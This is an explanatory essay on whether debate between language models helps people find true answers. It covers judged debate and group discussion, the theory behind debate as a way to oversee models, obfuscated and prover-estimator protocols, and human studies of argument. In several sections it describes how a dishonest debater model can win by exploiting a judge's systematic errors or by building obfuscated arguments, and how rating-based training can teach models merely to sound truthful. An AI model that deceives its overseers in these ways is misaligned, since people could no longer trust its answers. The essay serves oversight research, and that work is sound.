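# Can debate between language models track the truth?

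## What is debate between language models, and what would it mean for it to track truth?

Debate between language models is any procedure in which two or more models exchange arguments about a question before somebody settles on an answer. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some researchers use debate to get more accurate answers from existing models. Others hope it will let people check the work of models that know more than they do. The procedures differ considerably between these two uses. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. Their own definition requires at least two AI agents that work on the same task and can put opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes a single model that criticises its own draft.

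The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and gets better at predicting how human writing continues. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

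Human writing contains proofs and careful evidence, but also bluff, flattery, and claims that people repeat because everyone else does, and a model that predicts text well has to predict all of it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the example that a model absorbs far more medical research than any one doctor, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. Post-training corrects some of this. But if the people who rate answers cannot tell true ones from false ones, their ratings will teach a model merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. So a model that argues well may have learned to argue as people do, including how to win when they are wrong, and it is not obvious that a debate between two such models would help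 anyone find the truth.

### Group discussion

One example of a short question is whether Rome or New York lies farther north. The answer is Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude, though New York's colder winters suggest the opposite.

In group discussion, which the literature calls multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The standard version comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which Du, Li and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. Each copy first answers alone, and the copies can disagree because a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the question is whether Rome or New York is farther north. One copy answers Rome and gives the latitudes, about 42 degrees north against about 41, while the other two answer New York because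 it snows more there.

A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's instructions and asks for an updated response. One of the New York copies may switch to Rome because the latitudes show that answer is correct. But the Rome copy may also switch to New York because it is outnumbered. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the most common answer. If only one New York copy has switched, the group answers Rome by two votes to one, whereas a vote at the start would have given New York. Discussion can just as easily overturn a correct majority. Du and colleagues reported gains over both a single copy and a simple vote, but later work disputes this.

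Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, wrote the procedure down in a form that makes the natural comparison visible. Call the question $x$ and the first answer of copy $i$ $y_{i,0}$. In round $t$ the copy sees a set of answers from the round before, $R_i^{(t)}$, and produces a new one:

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$$

Here $D$ stands for one round of reading and revising. After $T$ rounds, a voting function $V$ picks the most common of the $N$ final answers:

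$$y_T = V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$$

With $T = 0$ rounds of discussion, group discussion is a majority vote, which picks the most common of several independent answers. Discussion with more rounds starts from the same answers, so any difference in the result comes from how the copies change each other's answers.

### Judged debate

In judged debate, two models argue for or against an answer, and a neutral judge decides between them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked out the idea in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose answers people cannot check directly.

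Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used rules similar to those in many later experiments. The experimenters fix two possible answers and assign one to each debater. In each of three rounds, the debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and each may use up to 150 words. They can think in a scratchpad that nobody else sees. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

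In the question about the two cities, one debater has to defend Rome and the other New York, regardless of which answer each would have given on its own. Rome's debater opens by citing the latitudes. New York's debater opens by citing the snow and calls Rome a southern, Mediterranean city. In the second round, Rome's debater replies that seas and winds shape a winter as well as latitude does, and New York's debater questions the figures. Both restate their case in the third round. The debaters don't switch sides or vote, so the outcome depends on how the judge assesses the exchange. A judge who cannot look up the latitudes has to work out which claims held up against the other side's objections.

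The judge may be a person or a model, and usually knows less or can do less than the debaters. In the hidden-text setting, debaters can read a source that the judge sees only through their quotations. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories, with a program that checked each quotation against the text. Michael and colleagues also used such stories, partly because judges can't know the plot of an obscure invented story in advance. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Other experimenters show the judge everything and rely on the debaters being more capable than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, took this approach without assigning sides. One model writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic can agree or disagree.

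### What counts as tracking truth

A debate tracks truth if its outcome depends on which answer is correct, so that accuracy (the share of questions that end with the right answer) is higher after the debate than in a fair comparison without one.

High accuracy alone does not meet this definition. A judge could believe whatever a strong model answers, an arrangement that Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call OpenTrust in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it blindly would therefore be highly accurate, but would accept its wrong answers as readily as its correct ones.

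To catch this, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The score difference compares the probability a judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. It is the natural log of the first probability minus the natural log of the second. If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge checks nothing, so both probabilities are 1 and the score difference is zero, as it should be. In a debate where identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The score difference then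 depends only on the judge's confidence in the true answer, and ordinary accuracy is a reasonable measure.

Most of the difficulty is in the remaining part, the "fair comparison". The table uses invented numbers for one judged debate and one group discussion.

| Procedure (invented numbers) | Accuracy with debate | Comparison | Accuracy of comparison | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged debate | 74% | Consultancy | 60% | 14 points |
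| Judged debate | 74% | The judge's first answer, before the debate | 68% | 6 points |
| Judged debate | 74% | The judge answering alone, with equal time to think | 74% | None |
| Group discussion | 78% | One model answering alone | 72% | 6 points |
| Group discussion | 78% | Majority vote of equal cost | 78% | None |

The 14 points and the zero are both accurate, but an advocate of judged debate would report the first and an opponent would report the second.

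Consultancy is the usual comparison for judged debate: a single model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced it with a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time while the judge asks questions. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where one persuasive source faces a rater who cannot check it. It is a low bar, though, and a little arithmetic shows why. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the true answers and a share $b$ of the false ones, accuracy is

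$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)$$

A judge who accepts 80% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones gets the 60% in the table. A judge who believes every consultant gets 50%, however many answers that judge knew beforehand. So consultancy can make judges less accurate than they would have been unaided, and debate then looks better merely because it does not. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer, because this removes the forced lying. But it also brings back some of the OpenTrust problem, since a judge who always agrees will look good whenever the model is usually right. They therefore score verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately and average the two.

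Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone shows whether the arguments helped the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or older and weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But on text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing over answering alone, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate. Quanta Magazine's summary that debate "always led to more accuracy" is true of this experiment only when debate is compared with consultancy.

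When the text is hidden, a judge working alone is too weak a baseline, because a judge without the story is close to guessing and any honest quotation helps. Khan and colleagues therefore added a judge who reads the whole text, whose accuracy gives a rough upper limit.

Another way to measure the effect of debate is to question the same judge before and after it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies. By design, roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Under consultancy, human accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.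 Before-and-after questions also show which judges changed their answers and in which direction. The average alone can't show this, since it would stay the same if ten people were corrected and ten were misled.

The main issue with group discussion is how much computation it uses. Three copies of a model that each answer three times produce nine answers, and nine answers from one model without any discussion might do as well. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 23 small open models. Across four sets of questions, discussion averaged 84.4%, four points above one model alone (80.4%) but slightly below a vote among nine independent answers (84.8%).

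Comparing discussion with voting at equal computation requires choosing what to count. The nine-answer vote matched the number of answers, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because every copy had to reread what the others had written. *MADIAVE* (2025) instead counted calls to the model, on a task of inferring attributes that the input only implies. With ten calls each to GPT-4o, discussion reached 87.91% and a vote 86.69%, compared with 85.68% for a single answer, so discussion sometimes performs better.

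Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead held constant the amount of text that models write while thinking. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed their results and found that discussion scored 7.7 points higher than a single model at 100 tokens of thinking, 1.2 points lower at 500, and 2.3 to 3.5 points lower from 1,000 to 10,000. The advantage at 100 tokens probably means little, because both systems ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

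### Why the test questions have known answers

All of these comparisons need somebody who knows the right answer, but judged debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Without known answers, an experimenter can still count how often each debater wins, and Khan and colleagues turn such wins into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings measure persuasiveness, however, and a persuasive debater may be wrong.

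The way around this is to test on questions that experts can answer, but without their help. Bowman and colleagues developed this design, called sandwiching, from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than an ordinary person and worse than an expert. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and experts only grade the result at the end. In their trial, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of the experts and let people chat with an assistant. These people beat the assistant alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who ask a model for software they could not check themselves.

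The questions also have to be hard enough for models to get some of them wrong. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models for this reason, because the strongest ones have almost no room to improve on the usual tests. Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest checkable problems they could find and settled on competitive programming and a set of abstract grid puzzles.

Methods that work on problems with an answer key may not work on problems without one. Elasky and colleagues call that a hypothesis. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that the tests so far had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions do not. Also, in most of these experiments, a model defends a falsehood because it is instructed to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that their results depend on the assumption that a model with bad aims of its own would behave similarly.

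## Why should argument lead to truth at all?

We need some reason to think that argument favours the truth in general before we can expect debate to work on questions that nobody can check. Computer scientists have offered one based on how a weak judge can check a strong debater's claims, and psychologists have offered another based on how people reason together.

### The case from computer science

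Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based their proposal on the premise that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole false story, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. They said that whether the premise holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Where it holds, debaters who train against each other to win should end up telling the truth, because a good opponent would expose a lie.

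Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists the beaches, the summer weather in Alaska or every other possible destination.

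All the points and replies that two debaters could make form a tree, and the right answer may depend on the whole tree, which is too large for any judge to read. A debate follows a single branch, which is informative because a strong opponent could have steered the debate elsewhere at every turn. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell which opening move is best, but can watch two strong players finish a game and count the score.

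Debate can narrow a false claim to a step that the judge can check. For example, suppose Alice says there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. The judge can add small numbers and test one number for primality, but has no time to count the primes. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split that count again.

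| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim | How Alice splits her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 18 | 19 | 11 up to 32, then 8 |
| 33 to 64 | 7 | 8 | 4 up to 48, then 4 |
| 49 to 64 | 3 | 4 | 2 up to 56, then 2 |
| 49 to 56 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 52, then 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 up to 50, then 0 |
| 49 to 50 | 0 | 1 | 49 is prime, 50 is not |

The judge notices that 49 is 7 times 7, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime in a different part of the range, but Bob would have picked that part instead. If she had said 18 at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick. Checking a count of the primes up to a billion this way takes only about 30 splits.

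Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, to describe how far this can go. A judge working alone can solve the problems in a class called P, where the time needed grows only moderately with the length of the question. If a single model hands over a solution and the judge checks it, they can deal with the class NP. A sudoku is like this, since filling in the grid is much harder than checking a full one. But for many questions no short solution exists that a judge could check. With an opponent, the judge can also handle questions of the form

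$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

This means that on question $q$ Alice has a statement $x$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($y$), the judge $H$ sides with her. Each further round adds another "there is a move such that, for every reply". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Computer scientists believe that it is far larger than NP.

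The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a program that always evaluates the last statement correctly. Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They took from it the hope that the judge's weakness need not limit what debaters can learn to do honestly.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports an experiment without language, in which two debaters argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. Both debaters saw the image, but the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw nothing at first. One debater had to name the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single inked pixels, which they could not misreport, and the judge chose between the two digits. A search program picked the debaters' moves. When the judge saw six random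 pixels, it identified 59.4% of the images. After a debate over six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

The test was harder for the honest debater than it may sound, because the experimenters counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. But the liar had to commit to one digit in advance. When the experimenters let the liar's story change with the judge's guesses, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were the cause, since the honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing empty background where an 8 has ink, but the game allowed only inked pixels. So the truth had an advantage in this game, but a smaller one where the honest debater could not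 show the evidence it needed.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but a real debater may not. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) tested the 2018 proposal with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters used several kinds of tricks, such as being evasive or making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. Better rules dealt with much of this. To counter ambiguity, one rule lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.

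They found no rule that worked against what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but the argument has many steps, and neither debater knows which few are wrong. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Factoring shows how a false claim can win a debate. Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice splits her claim into "it has no factor below this point" and "it has no factor above it". At least one of these is false, but Bob, her opponent, would have to find a factor to know which. He guesses which one to challenge, and Alice splits that one again. The debate almost always ends on a small range that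 contains no factor, so Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool anyone for long, since Bob can explain to the judge that factoring is hard and testing is easy. Their physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports their answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove any conclusion they want.

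A judge who distrusts long arguments will also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments and had about 30 statements in each when less than half of it was done. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. An expert may also know an answer from long experience and have no argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can only trust arguments that are short enough to search for flaws at random, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

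One response is to make the honest debater's job easier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the problem is. For example, if a model has drafted a legal contract, a person might have to look at only a few sentences of it. But the debater must be able to write out its reasoning in full, in steps that a person could in principle check one by one. Bob can then point to the faulty step because it is written down. This avoids the obfuscated argument by ruling out the shortcuts that made debate attractive, and it doesn't help the expert who can't explain how they know. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a related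 setting in which a single model has to convince the judge without an opponent.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but changed Bob's task. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob no longer has to say which one is false, and only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that one. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, Alice receives

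$$r = a\,(h - \hat{p})$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here $\hat{p}$ is Bob's probability, $h$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is $+1$ if Alice called the estimate too low, $-1$ if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Suppose Bob says 90% and Alice calls that too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If nine out of ten such claims are true, her average gain is zero. In the earlier rounds, she earns rewards in a similar way for catching Bob's estimates contradicting one another.

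This removes much of the advantage of obfuscation. If Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can find it, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, she can't show that his estimate was far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find good enough estimates with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts.

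But an honest Alice can now lose with a correct argument. Imagine a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, the whole proof has only about a 37% chance of being right, and Alice can't point to any step where he is wrong by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable with constant $\rho$ if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. For the 1,000-step proof, $\rho$ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. There $\rho$ is only 4, because a quarter of the studies that favor the drug would have to be mistaken before the majority was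 in doubt.

Science and law often rely on many pieces of evidence that support one another, so the condition may hold for a good share of real questions. It fits mathematics and software worse, since one wrong line can invalidate a proof or break a program. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, which is safer than accepting a false one. The theorem originally relied on a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper later, found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

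### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Even if Bob can find every flaw, the judge still has to recognise it. Many people would say that 51 is prime, though it is 3 times 17. If the judge is one of them, Alice can claim there are 19 primes up to 64 and count 51 as the extra one. Bob picks the right half every time, the debate narrows to 51, and the judge rules for Alice. The judge is wrong about only one number in 64, but Alice can use that mistake to win every debate. Random mistakes do much less damage, because Alice can't plan around them.

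Irving and colleagues recognized this danger from the start. They asked whether people believe whatever they want to hear, and pointed to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. They also thought that judges might find the rules unnatural. In their form of debate, Alice wins by refuting any one of Bob's points, but a person may go on believing Bob because another of his points was moving. The worry is realistic, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that judges only have to be better than some threshold, because good debaters can then make up for their remaining weaknesses, but nobody knows where that threshold lies for people.

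A 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes a way to tolerate some errors. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, and nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule the judge, as long as his rule for doing so applies to no more than that fraction of questions. If Bob may overrule the judge about one number in 64, he will choose 51, and Alice's lie fails. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument would hold up under any set of errors of that size.

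This also has a drawback. An honest Alice who says there are exactly 18 primes now loses, because Bob can overrule the judge about 53, even though 53 is prime. She would have to say "between 17 and 19" to win. Questions that depend on a single fact can no longer be settled.

Another problem is which set of questions $\epsilon$ is a share of. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet, but debaters who train to win could steer towards strange questions on which people are usually wrong. A commenter on the post raised the related concern that, for a narrow question, everything relevant may be such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could overrule the judge on all of it. It is also hard to measure how often people are wrong about questions nobody can check. The suggested solutions were to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take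 more time, or to raise $\epsilon$ until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The post's side conceded that the second option isn't amazing.

Another remedy is to use several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. But if all three believe that 51 is prime, voting won't correct the error. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), showed that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk if their members are different enough. On this view, a jury's diversity matters more than its size, but experiments with panels of judges have only begun to test this.

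### The case from human reasoning

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber tried to explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already think and so bad at finding objections. This is strange if reasoning exists to help individuals find the truth. They proposed that reasoning evolved for argument, to persuade others and to decide when to let others persuade us. On this view, one-sidedness is not a defect in someone making a case, because they can leave the other side to somebody else, as lawyers do. The listener has to be more careful, because believing a bad argument can harm them.

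So we should expect people to be lazy about their own arguments and strict about other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons. Later they assessed reasons presented as someone else's, though one set was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid, so contrariness alone does not explain the rejections.

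If this is right, groups should do better than individuals on problems where a good argument exists. The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

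In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave this kind of problem to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six students. Half of the groups discussed the problem straight away, and 70% of them got it right. In the other half, the members answered alone before discussing it, and 80% of those groups got it right.

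If 9% of individuals can solve the task, a group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including someone who can. This suggests that some groups worked out the answer together, rather than being convinced by a member who already had it. But a sample of 32 is too small to rule out a true rate of 20%, and at that rate about 70% of groups would have started with a solver. In either case, the majority did not simply win, because most people begin with the wrong cards and a vote before the discussion would usually have chosen wrongly.

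The selection task is close to ideal for this, because almost anybody can see why the 7 must be turned over once someone explains it. Laughlin and Ellis described the general conditions in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). The group's members must agree on the basic rules, such as those of arithmetic, and have enough information between them. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when they hear it, and whoever is right must have the ability, time and will to explain it.

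Groups do much worse when these conditions fail. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of students choose between candidates for a student office. Together, the members of a group had enough information to identify the best candidate, but each had only a misleading part of it. No member could see that there was a decisive argument, so nobody could give it. The groups mostly talked about what everyone already knew and seldom chose the best candidate.

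Critics have also disputed the evolutionary claim. Jonathan Evans replied to Mercier and Sperber in a commentary titled *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* (2011). People reason alone to plan and to imagine what might happen, and it would be odd if this were only a by-product of arguing. For debate between models, this dispute matters less than whether arguers judge each other's arguments well. People could do so whatever reasoning evolved for, but that would not guarantee that language models can, since they did not go through the same evolution.

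Wanting the truth may not be enough either. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, built a mathematical model of two debaters who care about being right but dislike changing their minds. Each starts with a random set of opinions about a few statements. An argument such as "$p$, therefore $q$" rules out every set of opinions that accepts $p$ and rejects $q$, and a debater whose opinions it rules out must move to the nearest set that is left. A debater who ends up with $v$ true opinions after $d$ changes of mind gets

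$$u = w \cdot v - d$$

where $w$ is how much a true opinion is worth compared with the trouble of one revision. Both debaters gain if somebody makes bold arguments that rule out a lot of false positions, but each would like the other to bear the cost of being refuted. They can end up making cautious arguments that teach neither of them much. Raising $w$ sometimes made this worse, so debaters who cared more about the truth found less of it. And once some invalid arguments slipped through, a long debate could lead both of them away from the truth, and those who argued less did better. No people took part, so this shows what can happen and not how often it does.

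### What wins debates between people

Public debates resemble judged debate more than group problem-solving does, because the speakers don't expect to change their own minds. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) studied 118 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which invited experts argue for or against a motion. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. The researchers asked whether what the speakers said predicted the winner better than how they said it.

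A program trained on features of language, such as pronouns, emotional words, questions and the way speakers responded to each other, picked the winner 66.1% of the time. Always guessing the side that won more often would have given about 51%. Accuracy rose to 73.7% when the program also inferred which topics within each debate were strong or weak for each side. The execution of innocent people, for example, is a strong topic for those who want to abolish the death penalty. Applause and laughter alone gave 58.5%.

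Winners also used strong topics a little more often than losers, 59.5% of the time against 54.5%. Three people who did not know the results rated 44.4% of the topics strong for the winners and 30.1% strong for the losers, though they did not agree with each other very well. When winners changed the subject, they switched to a topic that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers.

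This suggests that debates are not all show, but it is weak evidence that they lead to truth. The program learned which topics were strong from which side won, so "strong" here means persuasive, not necessarily correct. Motions such as whether to abolish the death penalty have no agreed answer to check against, and a speaker who steers towards favourable topics is choosing what the audience hears about. In Irving and colleagues' form of debate, the opponent is supposed to prevent this by bringing the discussion back to the weakest point, but in these human debates the winners were better at changing the subject.

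### What each case requires

Judged debate depends mainly on the case from computer science, which has a separate judge and debaters whose only goal is to win. Group discussion is closer to the case from human reasoning, because every participant both argues and judges. The two cases depend on different conditions, so a result that supports one may be only weak evidence for the other.

| | Judged debate | Group discussion |
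|---|---|---|
| The arguers' ability | They are about equally strong, and the honest one can find the flaw in a lie or estimate how likely each part is to be true | Somebody has the right answer, or the group can put it together, and can explain it |
| The arguers' motives | Each tries to win and attacks the other's weakest point | They disagree at first, say what they know and will change their minds for a good reason |
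| Whoever judges | Is right about the final step, and has few errors that a debater can steer towards | Is stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, and does not just follow the majority |
| The question | Splits into steps that the judge can check, and the answer survives small mistakes | Has an answer that others can recognise as right once they hear the argument |

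## What habits of argument do models take from human text?

Argument favours the truth under certain conditions, and whether language models meet them depends on how they have learned to argue. Researchers have studied this by giving models and people the same questions and comparing what they write.

Researchers know much less about where the models' habits come from. Nearly every study tested finished models, and a habit looks the same in their text whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

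### Models and people on the same questions

Much of the evidence comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) used 13,498 posts on social and political topics from before language models were common. For each post, the researchers collected the human replies with the most and the fewest votes. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write one reply each, telling each model it had one chance to change the writer's view. Programs trained on earlier collections of rated arguments then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on 27 aspects of quality, such as sound reasoning and respect.

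The models' replies looked more like textbook examples of good argument than the human replies did, scoring on average 0.31 higher on impact and 0.18 higher on cogency. The models also used more words associated with trust and anticipation, and expressed less negative emotion. People used a more varied vocabulary, more often asked others to justify themselves, and scored 0.35 higher on referring to other people in the discussion.

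These scores call for some caution. Dönmez and colleagues describe them as noisy stand-ins for human judgement. In an exchange about automation, one person wrote that Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week and that we now work longer than ever. GPT-3.5 replied that automation might create jobs in industries we can't imagine. The scoring program gave the person 0.23 for impact and GPT-3.5 0.99, although only the person had offered evidence that a reader could look up.

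The models' replies also resembled the posts they answered. Clearer posts tended to get clearer replies, with a correlation of 0.69 for the models and 0.44 for people (1 would mean that the two scores always rise and fall together, and 0 that they are unrelated). The three models' replies to the same post also resembled one another more than they resembled the most popular human reply, with average correlations across the quality scores of 0.51 and 0.25.

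A popular reply hasn't necessarily persuaded anyone. In *I understand your perspective* (2025), Dönmez and Falenska compared replies from the same three models with 7,254 human comments that had changed the original poster's mind, as the poster had confirmed on the forum. Nearly every model reply contained an expression of trust, often an opening such as "I understand your perspective". In the persuasive human comments, this was one of the rarest of the nine kinds of appeal the researchers looked for. Those comments stood out from other human comments by conveying knowledge more often, and the models' odds of doing so were 47% lower.

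Yet other readers preferred the model's arguments. Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a human comment that had changed the poster's mind and a reply from GPT-3.5. For 83 of the posts, most workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. They may have been wrong, since they were guessing about somebody else and the posters never saw GPT-3.5's replies. But a debate judge is in much the same position as these workers, because the judge also reads two arguments and chooses between them.

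GPT-3.5 and the two small open models are now several generations old. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which competed with 20 experienced human debaters across 100 Oxford-style debates, in which speakers take turns arguing for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters by average score. It generally beat the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and was about equal to them on evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether the model or a person had argued it.

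By 2024 a model could compete with practised debaters, though its advantage was mainly in delivery. Neither the forum studies nor the Oxford-style debates tested whether the winning arguments were true.

### A narrower range of arguments

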